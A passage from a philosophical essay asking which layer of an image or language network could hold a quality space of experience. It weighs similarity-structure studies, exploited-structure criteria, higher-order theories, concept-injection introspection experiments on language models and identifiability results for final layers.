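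A more basic difficulty is that most of these studies don't compare similarity structures. Of the 25 studies in López-Cardona and colleagues' review, 22 fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from a layer's activations. Such a formula can stretch some directions and ignore others, so it could predict a colour-sensitive patch of cortex equally well from any layer of the toy network, even though which pictures are most alike differs from layer to layer. Common fitting methods penalise large weights, which gives prominent differences some advantage, but a high score is still mainly evidence about what information a layer contains.

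### From a useful layer to a quality space

Text-embedding tasks are better in this respect, because grouping and ranking texts depend directly on distances. But researchers supply both the tasks and the procedure that uses the activations. A layer can order texts in a way that suits a search engine even if the network itself never uses that order.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a clear case of this gap using school science questions. When they trained a classifier on each layer's activations, accuracy was highest in layers 25% to 75% of the way through the model. When they instead applied the model's own output map to each layer, accuracy in the larger models hardly improved until about halfway and then rose steeply.

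Averaging over many tasks can also favour the middle because it is a compromise. Suppose one group of people judges the toy network's pictures exactly as the first layer orders them, and another group judges them exactly as the third layer does. The second layer then has the highest average rank correlation with the two groups, 0.87 compared with 0.75 for the first and third layers, though it is not the best match for either group. This can't fully explain Skean and colleagues' results, since intermediate layers did best on nearly every individual task, but it is a reason to look at each task separately.

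The best layer also varies with the network, its training and the task. Skean and colleagues found that later layers classified photographs better in several image transformers, including ViT and DINOv2, but that the middle layers did best in AIM, which predicts the next patch of a picture. For answering questions about pictures, however, *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that DINOv2's best layer is in the middle. It also describes training changes that moved an image network's best layer for detecting objects deeper into the network. *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in networks trained on the gene activity of single cells, the best layer for tracing how cells develop was consistently 60% of the way through the network, while the best layer for predicting how cells respond to interventions ranged from 0%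 to 96%.

"The middle" is therefore a wide range. In an 80-layer model, 40 layers lie between 25% and 75% of the depth. That wouldn't matter if similarity structure barely changed within the range, as may be true of some transformers. But in ResNet152, a photograph's neighbours keep changing throughout the middle half, so that half would contain several quite different candidates for the quality space.

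### An intermediate level is not a layer number

Prinz defines the intermediate level by what it represents, not by how many steps come before it. In some image networks, the middle layers fit this definition reasonably well. The middle layers that Mahaut and Baroni studied grouped four-legged mammals together, often in the same pose, so they represented more than local colour and texture but still kept information about how an animal was standing. But DINOv2's late layers might fit just as well, because they preserved both surface similarity and meaning.

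In language models, the middle layers seem to correspond to Prinz and Jackendoff's high level rather than their intermediate one. Sentences best match their translations in the middle layers, so these layers seem to group texts by meaning more than by wording. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) reports that middle layers are typically the best at predicting activity in regions that respond to the same concept in words and in pictures. Prinz and Jackendoff place meaning at the high level, which they say we never experience. If a text model has anything like their intermediate level, it is more likely to be in the early layers, which keep track of wording, or near the end, where information about particular words returns.

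Someone who thinks we do experience concepts can avoid this problem, but they can no longer cite Jackendoff and Prinz for support. Their only evidence for the middle layers of a language model would then come from machine learning.

### When several measures agree

A defender can reply that the measures are more convincing together than separately. If text tasks, brain recordings, intrinsic dimension and nearest neighbours all point to the same stretch of a network, the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. The network probably has a real stage there, however we number its layers.

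The clearest example is Pythia 6.9B. Its intrinsic dimension peaks at layer 13, and it predicts brain scans best at layer 13 and electrode recordings best at layer 12. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello followed the model through training and found that the peak in dimension moved before settling near the layers that best predict brain activity, so the position of those layers in the design alone doesn't explain the agreement. The results on translation, and on the long middle phase in which a passage's neighbours differ from those at the first layer, are also consistent with this view.

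The reply is a fairly strong argument that many language models have such a stage. It is weaker than the number of measures suggests, because layers probably score well on several of them for the same reason, that they represent the general meaning of a text. The measures could therefore give similar results and still all fail to detect a different similarity structure on which the network's behaviour depends. To show that this stage holds the quality space, a defender also needs a reason why mental qualities would belong to it rather than to another equally real stage. Prinz has such a reason for human vision, because the contents of the intermediate level match the contents of experience, which we know from our own case. We have no comparable starting point for a network.

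## The view that the right layer is the one later processing or a higher-order state uses

Researchers can find out what the rest of a network does with each layer, though nobody can check the layers against the network's experiences. Two groups of theorists think that which brain states matter for experience depends on what the rest of the brain does with them. Paßler and Doerig argue that the similarities among the relevant brain states must shape what people report. Higher-order theorists hold that a state is conscious only if another state of the same system represents or monitors it. Applied to networks, both ideas would mean choosing a layer by what takes it as input, rather than by its depth or its match with human judgments.

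### Why the structure has to shape reports

All evidence about quality spaces comes from behaviour, mostly from people's reports about what looks like what. Paßler and Doerig build an argument on this fact. It has three premises:

1. The structure of experience has a matching structure in the brain.
2. Under normal conditions, people's similarity reports follow the structure of their experience.
3. The match between brain and experience can explain why reports follow experience only if the brain structure also shapes the reports, in a way that preserves its similarities.

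They conclude that anyone who wants a testable theory should look for brain structures that shape reports in this way. If an area's similarities never affected behaviour, its match with colour space would mean as little as the chance resemblance between an ant's trail and Winston Churchill in Hilary Putnam's example.

The third premise is the easiest to challenge. Suppose an early brain area feeds two later ones, one that produces reports and one that is the basis of experience. Both could inherit the same circular arrangement of colours from the early area. Reports would then match experience even though the area that is the basis of experience had no influence on them.

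Paßler and Doerig could reply that damage to the second area would then change what people experience without changing anything they report, so no experiment could reveal the change. That is a good reason for researchers to set the possibility aside, but it doesn't show that it is false.

### Four criteria for a structure that counts

The argument draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of exploited structure, meaning similarity relations that later processing uses. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the best-known example, the place cells of rats. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together. Several models of route planning suggest that the rat's brain uses these links between cells to find the shortest way to a goal.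 If so, the match between the cells and the places helps explain why the rat reaches the goal.

Paßler and Doerig turn this idea into four criteria. The sensitivity criterion requires that changes in a structure affect later processing. The physical layout of neurons fails this criterion. In the visual cortex, neurons that respond to neighbouring parts of the scene lie side by side, but moving a neuron while keeping all its connections would leave every signal the same. The order in which software lists a layer's units also fails, for the same reason.

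Under the organisation criterion, the difference must also be systematic, so that similar states have similar effects. Paul Revere's lantern code, "one if by land, two if by sea", did not meet this criterion, because the numbers were arbitrary. A lantern that shone more brightly for a larger army would have met it. Paßler and Doerig use the criterion against integrated information theory, which ties experience to everything a system's parts could cause in one another. Disabling neurons that are already silent would change this structure of possible effects, but not current processing or any report.

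The exploitation criterion requires later processing to use the relations between states. Shea gives honeybees as an example of a system that doesn't meet it. A bee's dance has more waggles when the nectar is farther away, and the other bees fly farther in response. But they respond to each dance separately and never compare two dances to work out how far apart two sources are, so they don't exploit the relations between dances.

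The contextualisation criterion concerns what the dimensions of a space stand for. Colour has a red–green and a blue–yellow dimension, and emotion arguably has two dimensions, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to aroused. Two groups of neurons could therefore have activations arranged in exactly the same way, one for colour and the other for emotion. The only way to tell which group represents colour would be to look at where each group's input comes from and where its output goes, which a dissimilarity matrix doesn't show.

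### When a read-out discards similarities

A read-out is any later process that takes a layer's activation as its input. Paßler and Doerig describe a "winner-takes-all" read-out, which would make a layer's similarities irrelevant because only the strongest signal gets through.

In an invented example, a layer has three units, which respond most strongly to red, orange and blue. Red produces the activation (5, 3, 0), orange produces (3, 5, 1) and blue produces (0, 1, 5). The distance from red to orange is 3 and the distance from red to blue is about 7.3, as one would expect. A winner-takes-all read-out turns the three activations into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair is now about 1.4 apart, so orange is no more like red than blue is.

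If later processing reads a layer by winner-takes-all, registering only which unit is most active, a researcher who recorded the layer would find a sensible colour space that the rest of the system never used. Paßler and Doerig note that Zaidi and Conway proposed this kind of read-out for colour in 2019, so the ring of colours that Brouwer and Heeger found in brain area V4 may not be enough to make V4 the basis of colour experience. People judge orange to be more like red than blue is. If everything that took input from V4 worked by winner-takes-all, those judgments would have to come from somewhere else.

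Most read-outs keep some similarities and lose others. If a read-out multiplies each activation by a table of weights W, the distance that matters to it between stimuli i and j is

‖W(x_i − x_j)‖

rather than the plain distance ‖x_i − x_j‖. The toy network of apples and balls shows how much the two can differ. At its first layer, the red apple is three times as far from the green apple as from the red ball. In what the next block computes from this layer, the two are equally near. For the output, which ignores colour, the red apple and the green apple are 0 units apart. The stream does carry the original numbers forward, but they matter only through what later stages compute from them. Nothing in the network uses the first layer's plain distances.

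The exploitation criterion picks out a layer together with a read-out, and two read-outs of one layer can use different similarities. A theorist also has to say which uses count. The toy network's blocks use colour but its output doesn't, and Paßler and Doerig require an effect on behaviour.

### Exploited structure in language models

Williams applies Shea's account to language models and separates two questions. One is whether later processing is causally sensitive to a relation between activations. The other is whether the match between that relation and something outside the model helps explain the model's success.

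Williams's best evidence of causal sensitivity is a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They asked language models for the capital of Poland, after giving France and Paris as an example. At certain layers, the model added a vector to the stream, which changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing China, it tended to produce "Beijing". The models seem to use a consistent offset between countries and capitals. However, the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and sensitivity to one offset doesn't show sensitivity to distance in general. Williams thinks researchers will have to test each kind of relation separately.

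The question about success is harder to answer for models trained only on text. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the activations for colour words in BERT and two similar models had a modest but real match with human colour space. But people use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the models may have succeeded because their activations matched patterns of word use, which also match colour space.

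Williams suggests looking at what training rewarded. Training to predict the next word rewards probable text. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most writers hadn't yet noticed, "Warsaw" would still be a successful prediction. Later training on human ratings can reward true answers, which gives a better reason to say that the model succeeds because it matches the world. If Williams is right, two models with identical distances between colour words could represent different things.

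### What each part of a transformer reads

Shea and Paßler and Doerig wrote mainly about brains, so applying their criteria to a transformer's wiring is an extension. In each block, attention brings information to a position in the text from that position and earlier ones. Let x_t be the stream at position t as it enters the block. An attention head, one of several attention units working side by side, computes a score for each position s up to t:

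score(t, s) = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_s) / √d

Here W_Q and W_K are tables of learned numbers, and d is the length of the vectors they produce. The head converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to its score. It then takes a weighted average of information from those positions and adds the result to the stream at t.

Each block therefore uses the stream vector entering it at a given position to compute its output there, and its attention heads can also use that vector at every later position. In a model with 80 blocks, a word in the middle of a prompt has 80 stream vectors that blocks use in this way.

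Unlike vectors from earlier layers, the vector after the last block is used only by the output map, because no block remains to carry it to later positions. When the model answers a question about a prompt, it uses only the last of the output scores at the prompt positions. Rearranging the final-layer vectors for all the earlier words would not change the answer, so those vectors fail the sensitivity criterion.

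The final-layer vector at the position that produces the next word does count as used, because the scores for the next word depend on it. It can affect later positions only through the word the model chooses. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the top-scoring word, so the choice is a winner-takes-all read-out.

Many earlier layers are likely to pass the sensitivity criterion, and the organisation criterion will seldom narrow them down to one, because similar activations will usually have similar effects at many layers. A read-out that multiplies activations by fixed weights can't turn a tiny difference between them into a huge one unless the weights are huge.

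The exploitation criterion is more selective, but how much more depends on how strictly it is read. An image classifier that receives one picture at a time never compares two pictures, so on the strict reading suggested by the bee example, it doesn't exploit the relations between its activations at any layer, however orderly those relations are. On a looser reading, a layer qualifies if pictures with similar activations there get similar output scores, so many layers could qualify. Paßler and Doerig need at least the looser reading, because their argument requires the structure to show up in reports. Their use of the bee example suggests that they also accept the strict one.

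Transformers have a better chance of passing the strict test. If a prompt contains two colours, attention can compare the vectors at their positions directly, since the score above is a kind of similarity. But each head has its own measure of similarity, because W_Q and W_K can ignore some directions and stretch others, so two heads in one block can rank the same stimuli differently. A head can also put nearly all its weight on one position. If one position's score is 10 higher than another's, it gets about 22,000 times the weight, and the exact similarity of the lower-scoring position makes almost no difference.

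For a model that can answer similarity questions, the natural candidates are therefore the layers at which attention moves information about the stimuli to the position where the model produces its answer. There may well be several such layers, because different heads can do this at different blocks.

### Three kinds of higher-order theory

Higher-order theorists can narrow the choice further by counting only the read-outs that monitor the system's own states. Fleming and Shea show that higher-order theories differ on which states' similarities then matter.

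Full-content theories hold that a higher-order state has to repeat the content of the state it represents. Rosenthal's theory is one of these, because on his theory what an experience is like depends on where a higher-order thought locates the quality in its quality space. Rosenthal also holds that a person can appreciate the relation between two qualities only when they occur together.

Fleming and Shea put Stanislas Dehaene's workspace theory in the same group. On his theory, information becomes conscious when the brain copies it into a central workspace and makes it widely available. The copy represents the world rather than another mental state, but it still has to carry the whole content.

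If a full-content theory is right, similarities in a sensory area that are missing from the higher-order state or workspace copy can affect behaviour but not experience. Researchers often look for such states in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Fleming and Shea report that activity there stretches or compresses sensory dimensions depending on whether they are relevant to the current task. Experience seems more stable than that, which might suggest that the prefrontal structure isn't the structure of experience. But they add that similarity judgments also change with attention and task, so experience may change too.

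In his theory of perceptual reality monitoring, Hakwan Lau proposes that a mechanism continuously sorts sensory signals into those that reflect the outside world and those that are noise or imagination. To do so, it gives each sensory state an index, much as a library catalogue gives each book a shelf mark. A shelf mark doesn't repeat the book's text, but books on similar subjects have similar shelf marks. Lau thinks experience gets its character from the similarities between these indices, not from those between the sensory states themselves.

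On lean theories, the higher-order state carries even less information. In the higher-order state space model, it holds only an estimate of how strong or reliable a sensory signal is, and the signal becomes conscious if the estimate is high enough. The sensory state's similarities to other sensory states then count toward the quality space without being copied into the higher-order state. Lean theories can therefore easily accommodate the idea that the shape of the whole space affects every experience. Full-content theories have more trouble, because the higher-order state would have to repeat the whole space.

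Suppose we add a monitor to the toy network that reads its second layer, (2c, 2k), where the red apple is equally near to the red ball and the green apple. The numbers for the monitor are invented:

| Theory | What the monitor holds | What fixes the quality space | Red apple's nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-content | an imperfect copy, (2c, k) | distances between copies | red ball |
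| Index | an index, (c, 2k) | distances between indices | green apple |
| Lean | a reliability score of 0.9 for every picture | distances at the second layer | red ball and green apple, tied |

If a transformer's monitor read layer 40 and produced its result at layer 45, a full-content or index theorist would choose layer 45 and a lean theorist would choose layer 40. The residual stream complicates this because it still contains at layer 45 most of what it contained at layer 40. A full-content theorist would have to separate the part of the layer 45 activation that represents the monitored state from the part that only carries that state forward.

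Paßler and Doerig raise a different problem for theories on which a workspace or higher-order state copies a sensory pattern. By their contextualisation criterion, a copy has the same content as the original only if suitable processes read it. Defenders of such theories therefore have to explain both where the copy is and which processes read it.

### Detecting concepts inserted into a model

Whether existing language models have anything like a monitor is an open question. In the most direct experiments, researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and test whether the model detects it. These experiments began with Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025.

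Lindsey made a vector for "bread" by recording a Claude model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words. Lindsey then added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at one layer while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model's answer was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

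Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. To check whether the vectors just made the model say yes, Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. This did not increase the number of yes answers. Random vectors worked much less well than concept vectors. Even when they were much longer, they led to reports of an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

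In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to respond to a sentence with an unrelated word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. Models usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the matching concept while the model was processing the sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own. Injecting the concept after the forced word did not have this effect, so the model's answer seems to depend on activations from before the word. Injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model and was ineffective at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts. So there may be no single monitored layer, even within one model.

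Lindsey also told models to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while writing out an unrelated sentence. In Opus 4.1, the word's vector was clearly present two-thirds of the way through the layers but had faded to its normal level by the final layer. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still present at the final layer. A researcher who looked only at the final layer of Opus 4.1 would miss the vector.

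### Where detection works best

Researchers have since repeated the detection experiment on models whose weights are public:

- Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts and mainly the model Gemma 3 27B.
- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two much larger models.

The table lists the best layer in each study. "Detected" means the model reported an injection, whether or not it named the right concept.

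| Study | Model | Best layer for injection | Result there | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about two-thirds through | about 20% detected and named | 0 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 37 of 62 | 39% detected | 0 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B | 30 of 94 | 54% detected, fewer named | 0 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 30 of 126 | 32% detected, 13% named | 0 |

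The rates aren't strictly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald, for example, averaged over several injection strengths and left out incoherent answers. Even so, the best depth varies a lot, from about a quarter to two-thirds of the way through the model. None of these models is among the newest, so the rates are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

The layer where injection works best also isn't necessarily the layer being monitored. An injected vector normally stays in the residual stream, so a process that reads layer 45 can respond to an injection at layer 30. The best depth for injection is probably a compromise between adding the concept in a form that later blocks can use and leaving enough blocks to detect it and prepare an answer.

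To find where detection happens, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of each feed-forward network after the injection, one at a time, with its average output when nothing was injected. Replacing the output at layer 45, just over 70% of the way through the model, had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39% to 24%. The same layer had the largest effect when they injected concepts at layer 29 instead of layer 37, which suggests that detection happens at a fairly fixed place.

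They then used a trained approximation of the network to break its feed-forward computations into simpler components. In layers 45 to 61 they found components, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering no. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of other components each respond to unusual activity in some direction and reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers returned the strongest gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from about 40% to 10%.

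The model's ability to name the concept depended on largely separate, later layers. Consistent with this, when Macar and colleagues supplied the beginning of an answer that already reported an injection, the model named the concept more often if they had injected it at a later layer. This is expected, because a vector for "bread" added near the output will tend to make the model output "bread".

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could locate an injected concept, rather than only detect one. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a prompt and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three fairly small models chose correctly 54%, 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers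 kept only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

In each model, one or two attention heads about half to two-thirds of the way through largely determined which position the model named. When Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one position and redirected these "router heads" to another, the new position became the most common answer. A separate group of 32 heads in somewhat earlier layers affected whether the model reported any position.

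The router heads mostly attended to the word after the injected one, so an earlier block must already have passed the information to that word. The heads therefore read a state computed from the altered state, not the altered state itself.

Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much for detection in Gemma 3 27B. This may be compatible with Zou and colleagues' result, since Zou and colleagues used different models and tasks and searched for groups of heads that work together.

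### Detection through earlier positions

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether later positions can use altered states at earlier ones. They injected a concept at layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model during the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The text was the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from what attention retrieved from the earlier positions.

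With a plain question, an injection raised the probability of a yes answer only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the model's output map to each layer to see what the model would have answered from that layer. The signal appeared at about layer 48, was strongest around layers 58 to 62, and faded sharply in the last two or three layers. So the model could carry clear information about the injection and still answer no. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late suppression in both of their models.

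The effect depended heavily on wording. A vague question about whether some concept seemed salient worked well even when meaningless filler text replaced the document. The document that helped Qwen made a Llama model worse. A success rate is therefore hard to treat as a measure of what a model can detect, because a different prompt might give a very different rate at the same layer.

### Rival explanations

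A model could report an injection without monitoring anything if injections simply made it say yes more often. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) finds that this bias entirely explains the rise in yes answers in a small model. Zou and colleagues' task avoids the problem, since a general bias towards yes wouldn't help a model choose among ten positions.

Lederman and Mahowald found that the bias explains part of the effect in large models too. At many layers, injecting a concept into Qwen made it as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At the other layers, Qwen still gave some absurd answers. After a strong injection at layer 30, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported its own injections more often than that, so a bias doesn't seem to explain all of its reports at those layers.

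Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a different explanation. In the usual experiment, the model's activations are unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so a model could do just as well by detecting only that something was unusual as by detecting that its activations had been altered. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nothing was injected. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart.

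This matters for Lau's theory in particular, because its proposed mechanism has to distinguish signals that come from outside from those that don't. The models in these trials seem to have failed at a similar task. But Lindsey found some evidence of such an ability in Claude. When a concept was injected over the words of a sentence, models could often report the concept when asked what they were thinking about, and copy the sentence correctly when asked for the text.

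Singh and colleagues also argue that even perfect detection wouldn't show that a model represents its own states. A simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length passed some limit. The rule would be accurate, and the altered state would cause its output, but nothing in it would represent the state as a state. Zou and colleagues reply in effect that noticing an internal change is introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't merely translate it into words.

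The two sides disagree partly about what "introspection" means. Rosenthal's theory needs the more demanding kind, because it requires a state that represents another state. A lean theory may need much less, since an estimate of reliability could be almost as simple as the rule about length.

### What the injections can show about a monitored layer

The experiments give reasonable evidence that some models have processes in their middle and later layers that respond to unusual activity in the stream. Whether such a process helps to choose a quality space depends on what information it carries. Lederman and Mahowald argue that it carries almost no information about which concept was present. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Wrong guesses also came earlier in the answer than right ones, which is consistent with the model detecting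 something first and identifying it later.

If that is right, the detecting process can't be the higher-order state that a full-content theory requires, because a state that registers only that something is unusual can't represent the difference between red and orange. The process would fit a lean theory better, with the quality space in the layers it reads, which in Gemma 3 27B would be somewhere before layer 45. But a lean theory needs a signal that lets ordinary perceptions through when they are reliable. The process in these experiments flags abnormal ones, and nobody has shown that it does anything when nothing is wrong.

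Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence that more content reaches the model's answers. They gave the model a list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. In the most favourable conditions, its answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. It identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may just make the model more likely to produce the concept's name, without the model recognising that anything was injected.

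The router heads come closest to an index, because their outputs differ clearly across the ten positions. But they index where in the text the change occurred, and Lau's theory requires an index of which quality is present.

A quality space also requires similarities, and none of these experiments was designed to measure them. A researcher could inject many colours, one at a time, and record which ones the model mistakes for which. If it confused red with orange more often than with blue, the state behind its answers would preserve some of the similarities among colours. The researcher could then compare the pattern of mistakes with the distances between colours at each layer.

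## The view that the final layer before the output has the best claim

A network's next output depends on the stimulus only through the final layer. The step from that layer to the output is simple, since a linear map produces scores and a fixed formula turns them into probabilities. An earlier layer's arrangement of stimuli must pass through many more blocks, which can bend, stretch or discard it before it affects the output. If a quality space should reflect what a system does, the final layer looks like the natural place to find it.

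The mathematics behind this view comes from machine-learning researchers who were not writing about mental qualities, so using it to locate a quality space extends their work.

### What the outputs determine

Let h(x) be the final layer's activation for input x, a list of M numbers, and let w_y be the list of weights for output y, which may be a word or a label. The score for y is w_y · h(x), and the softmax formula turns scores into probabilities:

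p(y|x) = exp(w_y · h(x)) / Σ_z exp(w_z · h(x))

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models give the same output probabilities for every input, their final layers before the output must be closely related.

The proof starts by dividing the probability of one output, y, by that of another, z. Both have the same denominator, which cancels:

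p(y|x) / p(z|x) = exp((w_y − w_z) · h(x))

The second model has the same ratio. Taking logarithms of both gives

(w_y − w_z) · h(x) = (w′_y − w′_z) · h′(x)

Now choose M pairs of outputs and write their weight differences as the rows of two square tables, D for the first model and D′ for the second. The M equations become one:

D h(x) = D′ h′(x)

If both tables have inverses, then

h(x) = D⁻¹D′ h′(x) = A h′(x)

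The matrix A is invertible and the same for every input, so an invertible linear map turns one network's final layer into the other's, however different the networks are before that point.

The result requires the two final layers to have the same number of dimensions, M. It also requires M linearly independent differences between the outputs' weight vectors, which takes at least M + 1 outputs. Roeder and colleagues assume that both models meet this second condition. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, state a version in which only one model has to meet it, provided that model's activations also span all M dimensions.

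Language models usually meet the theorem's condition easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 possible output tokens and a final layer of roughly a thousand numbers. Image classifiers may not meet it. ResNet152 has 2,048 numbers in its final layer but only 1,000 labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The toy network of apples and balls also fails the condition, because its output ignores colour, and the colour coordinate of its final layer could therefore hold anything without changing the output.

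### How much freedom earlier layers have

Outputs constrain earlier layers far less. The activations at an earlier layer could undergo any reversible transformation, even a nonlinear one, and the outputs would stay the same if the later layers began by undoing it. The outputs guarantee only that inputs with different output probabilities have different activations at that layer. A real network's later layers can't undo every transformation, so its design must impose some further limits, but Nielsen and colleagues describe identifying earlier layers as an open problem.

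Roeder and colleagues looked for this difference in GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of the model and compared the activations using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of activations correlate best. The models' final layers matched much better than three earlier layers did. The four models differ in width and don't give identical outputs, so the finding goes somewhat beyond the theorem.

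The final layer's advantage may disappear when we compare distances. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten language models by how they ranked the distances between the same pairs of texts. The average rank correlation between models was 0.61 at the last layer and 0.62 at a middle layer. The models and texts differ from those in the GPT-2 experiment, so the two results are not directly comparable. But both fit the theorem, which implies that models with the same outputs have the same final layer up to a linear map. It does not imply that the distances in that layer match.

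### The same outputs with different neighbours

A linear map can change which stimuli are nearest neighbours. For example, suppose the toy network's output reads both coordinates of the third layer, (c, 3k), and gives three labels scores of 9 times the first coordinate, 1 times the second, and 0. That is enough variety for the theorem to apply.

Now multiply the first coordinate by 9, so that the layer becomes (9c, 3k), and divide its output weight by 9. The scores are 9c, 3k and 0 both before and after, so nothing the network does has changed. The distances have:

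| The two pictures differ in | Original layer | Rescaled layer |
|---|---|---|
| kind only | 3 | 3 |
| colour only | 1 | 9 |
| both | 3.16 | 9.49 |

The red apple's nearest neighbour has changed from the green apple to the red ball. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.5, the same as between the toy network's first and third layers. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore differ at the final layer as much as two layers of one network do.

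Many real transformers would be easy to change in this way. They multiply each coordinate of the stream by a learned number just before the output map. Anyone with access to the weights could make one of these numbers nine times larger and the matching output weights nine times smaller.

An invertible linear map preserves some structure. If the activation for orange lies halfway between those for red and yellow in one model, it does so in the other. Points on a straight line stay in order, and the number of dimensions stays the same. But a quality space also has to represent whether red is more like orange than like purple, and the map can change that comparison if the three activations don't lie on a line.

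A defender could reply that the two versions of the toy network have different quality spaces even though they behave alike. That is consistent, but it removes the main reason for choosing the final layer, which was its close tie to behaviour, because the plain distances in that layer have no such tie.

The dispute is partly about which differences between representations matter. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar point about the popular idea that networks represent concepts as directions. It argues that this idea is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

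### Choosing a distance

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that training leaves distances undetermined in this way. As a remedy, they proposed choosing an inner product, the rule that determines lengths and angles in a space, that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. Language and gender can, for example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female.

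To turn this into a formula, they assumed that learning one such fact about a randomly chosen word tells us almost nothing about the other. If we learn that a word is French, for instance, we still don't know whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let C be the covariance table of the output weights, which records how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together. The inner product they chose for two lists of output weights u and v is uᵀC⁻¹v. For two activations, the matching distance is

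d(x, x′)² = (h(x) − h(x′))ᵀ C (h(x) − h(x′))

This equals the variance, across the vocabulary, of the change in output scores when x′ replaces x. Two inputs are far apart if swapping them raises some scores much more than others. Because the distance depends only on scores, rescaling a coordinate can't affect it. In both versions of the toy layer, a difference in colour changes the three scores by 9, 0 and 0, which gives a distance of 4.24, and a difference in kind gives 1.41. The red apple is therefore closer to the red ball in both.

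The right-angle rule doesn't lead to a single answer, however, because it leaves M numbers free for a layer with M dimensions. Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they use the simplest option, setting them all to 1.

They tested the proposal on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs of concepts had directions nearly at right angles to each other, except for related concepts such as different verb forms. Adding the male-to-female direction to the final layer made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making "King" more likely relative to "king".

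The right angles are weaker evidence than they look. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same inner product makes joy nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with random words gave similar results, and so did output weights that had never been trained. Random directions in a space with n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.02 when n is 2,000, so almost any two concepts will look independent. This criticism applies more to the directions of words than to the distances between stimuli, but it removes much of the support for this choice of inner product.

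All three researchers later changed the approach, with one new co-author. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, object that differences in scores are not differences in probability. A large change in the score of a word that the model would never produce makes no practical difference. They hold that two final-layer activations are close when they lead to similar output probabilities. For a small change δ in the activation, the change in the probabilities (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL) is approximately

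½ δᵀ C_x δ

Here C_x is again a covariance matrix of the output weights, but it weights each word by its probability after x, whereas the earlier proposal weighted all words equally. The new measure therefore varies across the final layer, so a step of fixed length can matter a great deal in one region and hardly at all in another.

Picozzi measures the distance between two whole sets of probabilities, p and q, with the Fisher–Rao distance. In one common scaling it is

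d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σ_y √(p_y q_y)

The distance ranges from 0, when the two sets of probabilities are identical, to π, when no output is possible under both. By this measure, the ten language models agreed much better about which texts were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

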